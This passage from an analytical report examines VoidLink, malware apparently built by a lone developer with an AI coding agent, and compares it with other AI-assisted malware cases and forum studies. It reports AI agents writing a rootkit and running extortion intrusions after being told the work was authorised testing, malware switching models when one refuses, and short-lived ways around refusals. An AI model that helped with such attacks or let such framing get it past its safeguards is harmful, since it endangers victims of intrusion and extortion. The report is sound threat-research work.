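The developers in the studies were also mostly improving existing programs, where changes must fit code that other people wrote and will have to maintain. VoidLink's developer was building something mostly new from a detailed specification, and apparently did not read the code closely. An agent should save much more time under those conditions, so a factor well above 1.2 is plausible for VoidLink, but the studies provide no support for a number like 30.

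People who use AI at work report larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but may not matter much to the project.

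VoidLink's dashboard may be a similar case. A calculation based on lines of code treats features such as the dashboard's three user account levels as labour saved, even if nobody would have paid for them.

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are also unreliable. In METR's first study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In the survey, seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could view the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

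### The same project a year later

AI agents have improved a great deal since November 2025. METR tracks this with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a skilled human would need, and says the AI usually finishes several times faster. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), updated the results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original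 results had shown the horizon doubling every four months, a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year, and the update, which added much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A model with a horizon of about five hours could build VoidLink, which represents 22 years of work by COCOMO's estimate, because the project consisted of many smaller tasks. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of VoidLink's plugins do not depend on one another, and the sprints divided the rest into pieces with their own tests. The developer's plan kept each piece small enough for the agent.

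With a model from late 2026, the developer could assign larger pieces of work, and would need to write fewer instructions and step in less often. The agent could probably handle more of the work that is hard to split up, such as finding out why a rootkit crashes on one version of Linux.

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, not how fast it works, so even an eightfold increase would not mean that VoidLink would now take an eighth of the time. The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

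METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. VoidLink probably falls between METR's tasks and most real work, since its specification had clear tests for each feature but its rootkit had to run on real machines.

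METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct idea of the change in speed. In this small experiment, people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a factor of 1.8. If the same factor applied to VoidLink, the week would become about four days. This estimate is rough, because the pilot used a single task and even its older model was newer than anything VoidLink's developer had in November 2025.

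Faster coding also helps less once other work takes up most of the time. Suppose the developer spent half the week testing and making decisions. An agent that wrote code five times as fast would cut the seven days to 4.2. Even an agent that wrote code instantly could not cut them below 3.5 unless it also took over some of the testing.

Deciding what to build may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful. Designing malware is a different job, and a model can copy ideas from existing frameworks. But someone who knows which features are worth having would probably still get much more out of the same agent than someone who doesn't.

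The subscription might cost more today. According to Amplifying, TRAE switched in February 2026 to plans that cost $3 to $100 a month, with allowances based on how much text the model processes. An agent that works longer on its own would use up the allowance faster. Even the $100 plan costs less than a day's wages at the lower of METR's two rates.

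## Other cases of attackers building tools with AI

Nearly any attacker can afford a coding agent that costs $10 a month, and many had used AI before VoidLink became public. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware. The figure covers only one AI company and does not show how good the malware was or whether anyone used it.

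Check Point made a narrower claim, that VoidLink was the first case of a capable developer having AI write advanced malware almost entirely. We can test this claim by comparing other cases with VoidLink on four points. VoidLink was probably the work of one person, AI wrote most of the program, the result was mostly of professional quality, and someone probably used it on victims.

### Inexperienced authors

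Check Point cited FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, as an example of what came before VoidLink. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. It sometimes demanded as little as $10,000, an unusually low ransom. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), published on 10 January, concluded that most of the group's operators were probably inexperienced. One prominent member had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data.

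FunkSec was a group, but one person may have written its ransomware. Most versions and part of the source code were uploaded to VirusTotal from Algeria, and Check Point thought the uploader was probably a single inexperienced author.

The evidence that FunkSec used AI is mostly stylistic. The group's public scripts had long comments in perfect English, while its members otherwise wrote very basic English, and the ransomware's source code had similar comments. FunkSec also posted messages connecting its ransomware to AI. Check Point thought the group had probably given a model the source code and published the reply, which would not show that a model had written the code. Check Point called the development "AI-assisted" and did not estimate how much AI had contributed.

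FunkSec's ransomware was poorly made. It called the same functions repeatedly, including the file-encryption function five times, where typical ransomware would need one call. Even so, only three antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged version 1.5 when it first appeared there. In 2025, Check Point presented FunkSec as a sign that AI could help beginners "quickly produce and refine advanced tools", but its analysis of the code better supports the contrast it later drew between FunkSec and VoidLink.

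It is unclear how many of the 85 victims were real. FunkSec recycled much of its "stolen" data from older leaks by politically motivated hackers, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that none of the listed victims had publicly confirmed an attack.

Unit 42 has better evidence that someone used the ransomware. It found seven FunkSec builds on customers' computers and judged them to be genuine attacker activity. But Check Point had already published a list that includes every FunkSec file Unit 42 lists, so some copies could have belonged to security staff studying a known threat. Unit 42 left out test accounts, which makes this less likely. It also took the fact that all seven builds were made within six days as a sign of AI. That is weak evidence, because a programmer can easily make small changes and rebuild a program seven times in an afternoon.

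A ransomware seller in Britain is a clearer example of AI making up for a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) labels the seller GTG-5004 and traces the advertisements back to January 2025. The basic ransomware cost $400, a kit with a control console cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or fixed the encryption or evasion features without Claude. An AI company can see what its users ask for, so it has much better evidence of a person's skill than an analyst who has only the finished malware. This evidence can still make someone look more dependent on AI than they are, since people also ask for help with things they could do themselves. But if Anthropic is right, the seller is an example of the novice uplift that some commentators wrongly saw in VoidLink.

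The quality of the seller's ransomware is harder to judge. Anthropic calls it capable and lists features found in professional malware, but does not report testing it against current security software. Anthropic also mentions no buyers or victims. It describes one person and banned one account, which is consistent with a lone seller, but several people could have shared the account.

### One operator and 17 organisations

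Another case in Anthropic's report involved less new software but did far more damage. An attacker labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, though its summary describes them as "potentially" affected. In the ransom notes, the attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, but the summary says demands occasionally went higher. The report does not say whether any of the organisations paid.

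Claude did much of the work that a criminal group would normally divide among its members. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped the operator move through the victims' networks, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. It also wrote some malware, mainly disguised versions of an existing tool and a replacement for it.

The operator seems to have known something about hacking, because they gave Claude a file describing their preferred methods. The file also presented the work as authorised security testing. VoidLink's developer may have included a section on legal compliance in the early instructions to the AI for a similar reason.

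Five months before Check Point made its claim about VoidLink, Anthropic concluded from this case that "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". Ankura's warning about one person and large criminal organisations also fits GTG-2002 much better than VoidLink, because this operator carried out the break-ins, the theft and the extortion. But GTG-2002 did not build anything like a framework that others could use.

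The evidence that GTG-2002 was one person is no stronger than the evidence that one person developed VoidLink. Anthropic describes a single cybercriminal, but it banned several accounts and does not explain how it ruled out a partner.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described another attack carried out with AI's help, this time by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Whether a case is "first" depends on how narrowly a company defines the category, so Anthropic's could be the first reported espionage campaign of its type and Check Point's the first documented framework of another.

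### A capable developer before VoidLink

The closest parallel to VoidLink is a one-page case in Anthropic's August report. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write Windows malware that took screenshots, stole data and posed as programs such as Zoom. According to the report, the developer had strong knowledge of how Windows works internally and understood assembly language, which is very close to the instructions a processor runs. The developer relied on Claude mainly to turn that knowledge into code, although Anthropic's heading for the case, "no-code malware", suggests a beginner.

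Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code, which directly connects the AI to the finished program. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might already be using the malware on victims. This is weak evidence, since the developer may have uploaded the files and could easily have made the connections appear to come from other countries.

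By August 2025, Anthropic had described a knowledgeable developer who directed an AI to write malware and refined the results over several rounds. This case weakens Check Point's claim that earlier AI-made malware came mainly from beginners or copied open-source tools.

The Russian-speaking developer's malware seems to have been much smaller than VoidLink. Its operator controlled it through a Telegram bot, and Anthropic mentions no purpose-built dashboard, plugin collection or long development plan. This is a judgement from a short list of features, since Anthropic does not report the program's length or how well it worked.

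In another case in the August report, a Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to improve a service that checked and resold stolen credit cards. Anthropic thought such work would "typically require teams of skilled developers". The service was not malware, and Anthropic does not say how many people ran it, but the idea that AI could replace a team of developers was familiar by January 2026.

### Cases reported after VoidLink

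Three cases that security companies reported later in 2026 have fairly detailed evidence, but none closely resembles VoidLink. Similar programs should have followed if VoidLink marked the start of a new era.

The earliest of the three is a program that the security company Darktrace caught on one of its honeypots. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) explains that the program broke into web servers through a known flaw and used them to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Account statistics published by the attacker's mining service showed 91 infected machines and total earnings of about £5. The account was earning £1.33 a day, so the attacker had been making money for roughly four days.

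Bill and Jones call the program "fully AI-generated", citing its thorough comments, a note describing it as educational, and an AI detector's verdict on parts of the code. These signs make AI use likely, but they can't establish that the AI wrote everything. One comment in the program is an instruction not to modify the function that performs the break-in. People often give coding assistants such instructions to protect code that already works. The attacker may therefore have taken that function from somewhere else and had the AI write the rest, although a model could also have written the warning.

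Darktrace's claim that "a single prompting session" was enough has even less support, because Darktrace had no record of the attacker using a model. Darktrace also did not identify the attacker or establish how many people were involved. The case does show that a simple program, probably written mostly by AI, can infect real machines.

Armored Likho, by contrast, is a professional group. SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (July 2026) covered findings by the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, describes attacks on government agencies and the electric power sector, with confirmed victims in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. Kaspersky attributes the attacks to Armored Likho with medium confidence because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools.

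Kaspersky attributed only the early stages of the malware to AI. These are small programs that download and start the main one, and their code contained wordy comments and emojis. The main program, BusySnake Stealer, steals passwords, documents and cryptocurrency keys. The developers had scrambled its code with a commercial product, which would have removed any comments and made AI use harder to detect.

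From what Kaspersky could see, the group used AI for the simplest and most disposable part of its toolkit. This saves some work and makes it easier to vary the early stages between attacks, which Kaspersky thinks makes the attacks harder to attribute. Helping an existing group in this way is very different from enabling one person to replace a group.

PhantomRaven is the case with the best evidence about the person behind it. Its author hid the malware in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported the security company CrowdStrike's finding that one attacker was behind it. This person had been active since November 2022 and claimed to be a bug bounty hunter, someone who reports security flaws to companies for a reward, and to have been paid by at least nine organisations.

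CrowdStrike is highly confident that a language model wrote PhantomRaven. Like Sysdig and Ontinue with VoidLink, it relied on the code itself, citing long comments, placeholder code and a statistical analysis of the text. CrowdStrike had no leaked plans like those for VoidLink.

The malware's author contacted the software-security company Endor Labs, denied any malicious intent and said they had collected the data to show organisations that they were vulnerable. Endor Labs reported the exchange in March 2026. It found no sign that the malware had taken actual passwords or keys. CrowdStrike had not seen any of the data for sale and thought the author probably used it only to look for rewards. But the programmers who installed the packages had not agreed to a test, and CrowdStrike says the author used break-ins as leverage to claim money.

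PhantomRaven was a real operation, apparently the work of one person using AI, but the program was much simpler than VoidLink. It gathered information about a programmer's computer and sent it to a server. It was also older than the reports of AI use suggest, since two other companies had flagged it in late October 2025, when it was already in more than 100 packages. That was about a month before the earliest known plan for VoidLink, so PhantomRaven's author can't have been copying it.

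ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026) summarises Kaspersky's research on a data-stealing program that its developer promoted as a service in late 2025, with a dashboard and a Discord server for customers. Kaspersky thought AI might have reduced the time and cost of development. The developer shut down the service's channels two months after the launch.

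Panther, a security-monitoring company, described another data-stealing program on npm that was probably for sale and at least partly written by AI. The author's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showed that they used AI coding agents. This is better evidence than comments alone, but it does not show how much of this program the agents wrote. The investigators did not find in either case that AI had written most of the product.

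### Malware that consults an AI model

VoidLink's developer used AI to build the implant, but the implant doesn't need AI to run. Some other malware contacts an AI model while running. Reports often call both kinds "AI malware", but people may have written the second kind without any AI help.

VOLTA steals data from Windows computers and uses a commercial AI model to estimate how much the victim is worth. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) reported Cisco Talos's analysis in November. VOLTA sends its request to Claude first and tries two other models if Claude refuses. The operator then receives a report ranking the stolen accounts and data by value, which saves the work of sorting through them. This use of AI is not evidence of who or what wrote VOLTA.

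Google found a different use of AI in HONESTCUE, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to generate code for the next stage of an attack. Sometimes the AI features are only for show, as in data-stealing malware that Unit 42 described as "AI Theater".

If malware needs an outside model, the company running that model can refuse its requests or block the account. VoidLink does not have this weakness. Ram Varadarajan's proposal for decoys that mislead an AI would also make more sense against VOLTA than against VoidLink, since fake documents on a computer could distort VOLTA's assessment of the victim.

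In another kind of case, an AI agent carries out the attack, as Claude did for GTG-2002. By late 2026, attackers no longer had to set up such an agent themselves. Darktrace reported in November that criminals and spies had been using ARTEX, a free set of AI agents for breaking into networks, since at least August. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. These attacks may matter more than VoidLink to most potential victims, but they do not show whether one person can build professional malware.

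### What VoidLink was first at

The table lists the cases in the order in which someone publicly reported the use of AI.

| Case and date of report | One person? | AI wrote most of it? | Professional quality? | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, January 2025 | No, though perhaps one programmer | Unclear, but AI probably helped | No | Probably, but the group's count is unreliable |
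| British ransomware seller, August 2025 | Apparently | Yes | Unclear | None known |
| Extortion operator, August 2025 | Apparently | Some tools; AI also ran much of the attack | Effective attack, little new software | Yes, at least 17 organisations by Anthropic's count |
| Russian-speaking developer, August 2025 | Apparently | Probably | Unclear, but the developer was skilled | Possibly |
| VoidLink, January 2026 | Probably | Yes | Mostly, with some faulty or unfinished parts | Probably, according to Cisco Talos |
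| Darktrace sample, February 2026 | Unknown | Probably | No | Yes, 91 machines |
| Armored Likho, July 2026 | No | Only the early stages, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes |
| PhantomRaven, September 2026 | Apparently | Probably | No | Yes, but no known theft of passwords |

VoidLink was not the first malware made with AI. It was probably not the first written mostly by AI either, since the British seller was advertising ransomware ten months before the earliest known plan for VoidLink.

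VoidLink has a better claim to be the first of its quality. None of the earlier programs is known to have combined a kernel rootkit, dozens of plugins and a server that builds parts to order. But nobody has tested these programs against one another, and they had different purposes. A more elaborate program is also not necessarily more harmful. GTG-2002, for example, reached 17 organisations with fairly modest tools.

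The strongest argument for calling VoidLink a first is that investigators could document its development so well. Check Point could compare the developer's plans with the program and test the same method. In the other cases where outside researchers suspected AI, they had to rely mainly on the code's style or on what the attackers said and did online.

Anthropic could see how people used Claude, whereas Check Point recovered only fragments of what VoidLink's developer had told the AI. Anthropic therefore had better evidence of who wrote the code, but Check Point's files show much more about how a large project went from a plan to a working program. Readers have to trust both companies to some extent, because Check Point did not publish the plans in full and most of the conversations and files in Anthropic's report are simulated examples.

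Check Point called VoidLink the "first evidence based case" of a capable developer using AI in this way. That claim is too broad unless "this way" means building something as large as VoidLink, because Anthropic had evidence five months earlier of a capable developer doing much the same on a smaller scale.

None of the later cases in the table repeats VoidLink's combination of a probable lone developer, mostly AI-written code and near-professional quality. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. But it wrote this only weeks after VoidLink was disclosed, and the statement did not cover ordinary criminals or lone developers.

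The lack of a known close match to VoidLink is weak evidence that none exists. The wordy comments that suggest AI wrote the code are easiest to find in simple scripts that nobody has compiled or scrambled, so investigators are more likely to recognise AI in crude malware than in sophisticated malware. If another lone developer made something similar and secured their server, analysts would probably attribute it to a team, as Check Point at first did with VoidLink.

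## What studies of cybercrime forums say about other offenders

VoidLink shows what a capable developer could do with AI in late 2025, but not how many other offenders could do the same. Most research on that question is based on cybercrime forums, where people trade stolen data, sell hacking tools and ask each other for help. These studies suggest that, at least until the middle of 2026, AI mainly helped people who could already program. But the people who post on forums may be quite unlike the person who made VoidLink.

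### The "Vibercrime" study

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which first appeared in March, examines how whole forum communities use AI. An earlier study of the same subject covered only 160 discussions.

The title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex" (a phrase from a science-fiction series), AI agents let one person run an operation that now takes a gang. In "vibercrime", offenders use AI for coding and routine chores, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The word comes from "vibe coding", in which someone tells a model in ordinary language what a program should do and pays little attention to the code it writes.

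The researchers searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read about 3,200 of these closely. They had picked 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to pick the rest, which seemed to be about vibe coding. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

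The random threads were essential because the model's selection alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. That selection consisted almost entirely of long discussions of vibe coding, which were rare. The model flagged only 2.7% of the threads, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but few signs of success with it. Most members who said AI helped them code already knew how to program. They used it for routine tasks such as finding errors, often in their day jobs or hobby projects. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where profit depends on producing a lot of text cheaply.

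The researchers' explanation is that most offenders buy or copy malware rather than write it, and spend their time on customers, payments and avoiding account bans. A beginner who wants a program that steals passwords can already get one, so a model is useful to them only if it does better than existing tools. Uplift is also measured against those tools, and by that standard beginners had gained very little.

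The original data end on 10 December 2025, six days after the date of VoidLink's first known working version. The researchers later extended them to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as the software industry did. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. The original finding that few offenders used AI to code was out of date within months, but the finding that doing so took skill held up.

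VoidLink fits the second finding, since its developer evidently knew what to ask for. The paper calls this way of working "vibe engineering", where an experienced person directs the AI in small steps. But in the paper's "vibercrime" scenario, skilled offenders become only modestly more productive, and VoidLink's developer may have gained much more.

### Whether safeguards hold beginners back

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for malware and ban customers who persist. Hughes and colleagues argue that these safeguards prevent beginners from using AI for crime on a large scale, even though people sometimes get past them. Their main evidence is that from late 2024 forum members complained that ways around the restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. It is hard to build a business on such short-lived methods. The researchers compare the safeguards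 to police action against criminal services, which seldom eliminates the services but makes them more expensive and troublesome to run.

The argument is plausible, but the study's other findings suggest that safeguards were not the only obstacle. Since 2023, sellers had offered "Dark AI" services, supposedly unrestricted chatbots. Forum members reported that these also failed to produce usable code unless an expert guided them. The self-described developers of one service admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, freely available model.

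Beginners could therefore choose between a capable model with safeguards and a weak one without them, and neither helped them much. We can't tell from the study whether they would have succeeded with a capable model that refused nothing. If not, lack of skill would be the real barrier, and the safeguards would matter less than the researchers believe.

Safeguards are also less of an obstacle for skilled offenders, because much of what they need is ordinary programming. A request for a web dashboard with three levels of user, for example, gives no grounds for refusal. But VoidLink's developer also got a commercial coding agent to write a rootkit, a request that its safeguards should have blocked.

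### Check Point's standard of comparison

Check Point Research reached a similar view of forum members in its March digest. It called VoidLink "the standard we measure against" and said most of what it saw on forums fell far short of that. Members typically asked a model for malware as if typing a query into a search engine, and got unsophisticated results. VoidLink's developer, by contrast, had given the agent a detailed specification.

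Check Point and a group of academics agree, which is reassuring, especially as a security company has more to gain from alarming people. But Check Point's evidence is much thinner. Its digest illustrates the findings with screenshots of individual posts and does not state how many posts its researchers read or how they chose them.

VoidLink is also an awkward standard for judging forum members. The digest states as fact that a single developer made it, which was only called "likely" in January, and counts only the week after 27 November as development time. If two people made VoidLink, or if one person had been working on it since the summer, forum members are not as far behind as the digest suggests.

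Check Point offers two arguments for taking VoidLink seriously despite the poor results on forums. One is that capable users of AI "leave far fewer traces in open forums", so forum data understate how much has changed. This is probably true of VoidLink's developer, since nobody has publicly linked that person to any forum posts. But the argument would sound just as convincing if no other developers like this one existed. It is a good reason not to treat a lack of forum evidence as proof that nothing has changed, but it can't be used to estimate the size of any change.

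The digest also argues that analysts should consider AI from the outset, because Check Point had missed it in VoidLink. Its summary advises treating AI involvement as "a possibility", which is sensible because it would have made Check Point slower to assume that VoidLink came from a team. Later, the digest makes a stronger recommendation, calling for a "default working assumption" that AI was involved, even when there are no visible indicators.

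By mid-2026 the stronger version was probably right if it meant only that AI had helped in some way, since so many programmers, criminal or not, used it for something. It becomes risky when an analyst also assumes, without separate evidence, that AI wrote most of a program or that one person made it. Analysts also need to know what evidence would overturn the presumption, and Check Point does not say. If companies began counting presumed cases, their figures would show a rise in AI-written malware whether or not there had been one.

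### Who gets noticed

VoidLink's origin came to light only because its developer made a mistake, so it is impossible to estimate how common such projects are. A single known case would be consistent with about 50 projects if one in 50 such developers makes a mistake that researchers notice, but with only about two if half of them do.

The same problem affects most of what is known about attackers' use of AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that every operation it describes came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. In one case, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, and researchers pieced the break-ins together from the attacker's servers. The known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers and customers of AI companies that monitor their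 models and publish what they find.

Forums have nearly the opposite bias. Anyone can join the ones that Hughes and colleagues studied, so they attract beginners with questions and sellers looking for customers. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see invite-only groups or people who communicate only in private. A small share of members also write much of the content. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found that 8.8% of users had written 48.4% of the content.

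Sundriyal and colleagues also found that AI was a common subject in communities that discuss hacking, stolen cards and fraud techniques, but hardly came up in those that discuss forged documents, banks and money laundering. Counting posts can't show whether AI is of little help with those jobs or the people who do them say less about their methods.

When a method works, someone on the forums usually starts selling it, or at least a guide to it. Hughes and colleagues would have expected to see such a market if AI had turned beginners into malware authors, but they found only trivial products. This is a good reply to the charge that they were looking in the wrong place.

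The reply works well for beginners, because they look for help on forums. It works less well for a skilled developer who builds a tool for private use, or who sells malware without mentioning how they made it. For example, a customer who read the British ransomware seller's advertisements might never have guessed that the seller depended on Claude. Forum data are therefore a poor guide to people like VoidLink's developer, even though they are a fairly good guide to beginners.

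One capable developer can also affect many other offenders by selling to them. EvilTokens, a phishing service with built-in language models, was on sale by April 2026 and advertised on forums. Check Point Research points out that its customers need no knowledge of AI. Check Point also thought VoidLink's developer might have meant to sell the framework. If so, the buyers' own skill at writing prompts would hardly matter, although they could already buy or copy other frameworks.

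### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts and published in February, finds that AI systems are particularly good at discovering software flaws and writing malicious code. It also states that underground markets now sell AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that "lower the skill threshold for conducting attacks".

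The Safety Report's statement seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found that AI had not significantly reduced the skill barrier. The report cites two industry reports for it, apparently including the Anthropic report that described the British seller. But ready-made ransomware lowered the threshold for its buyers long before anyone used AI to write it. Showing that AI lowered it further would require evidence that the AI-made products are cheaper, better or easier to find than the older ones.

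Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about how attacks changed between 2024 and 2025. They conclude that AI seems to have contributed to the faster development of attack tools, but that other factors probably mattered more. They consider it unclear whether AI enabled substantial attacks that were beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication. For data theft, they think some offenders would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. They also warn that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

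The report therefore supports the claim that AI helps people write malware, but it does not show how many more people can now write it. Its figures also predate the models of 2026.

### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards work best when offenders have to use a model on its maker's servers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its files so that other people can run it on their own machines. The maker can't see what they do with it or take it back. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant limit on efforts to prevent misuse.

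In early 2026 the limit did not seem to matter much. According to Check Point's March digest, forum members at every skill level were trying such models, with poor results. Members estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". In July, Check Point Research found that most offenders still preferred commercial models.

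The models improved quickly after that. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and then published its weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3 came close to leading Western models on popular tests. British and American government institutes jointly tested its hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the best American models at attacking software but ahead of its open-weight rival GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

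Moonshot was more careful with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

Moonshot measured the effect on a test in which the model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 solved only 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored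 85.7% on the same test, so people could already download a model slightly better at these tasks than the one Moonshot released.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the comparison as rare, but notes that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download. Moonshot argues in its defence that better closed models had already been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews.

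For a project like VoidLink, the removal would probably make even less difference than these scores suggest. The test measures how well a model breaks into software, whereas VoidLink's developer mostly needed a model that could write a large program from a specification. K3.1 Pro is very good at that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. K3.1 Pro probably programs better than any model VoidLink's developer could have used in November 2025.

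Size remains an obstacle to running a model at home. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most offenders would have to use a model that a company runs for them, and that company could monitor its customers.

Strong open-weight models will nevertheless provide a better test of the argument about safeguards, because beginners no longer have to choose between a capable model and an unrestricted one. The existing forum studies were too early to provide that test. Sundriyal and colleagues' data end in January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues' end on 10 July, a few days before Moonshot announced K3.
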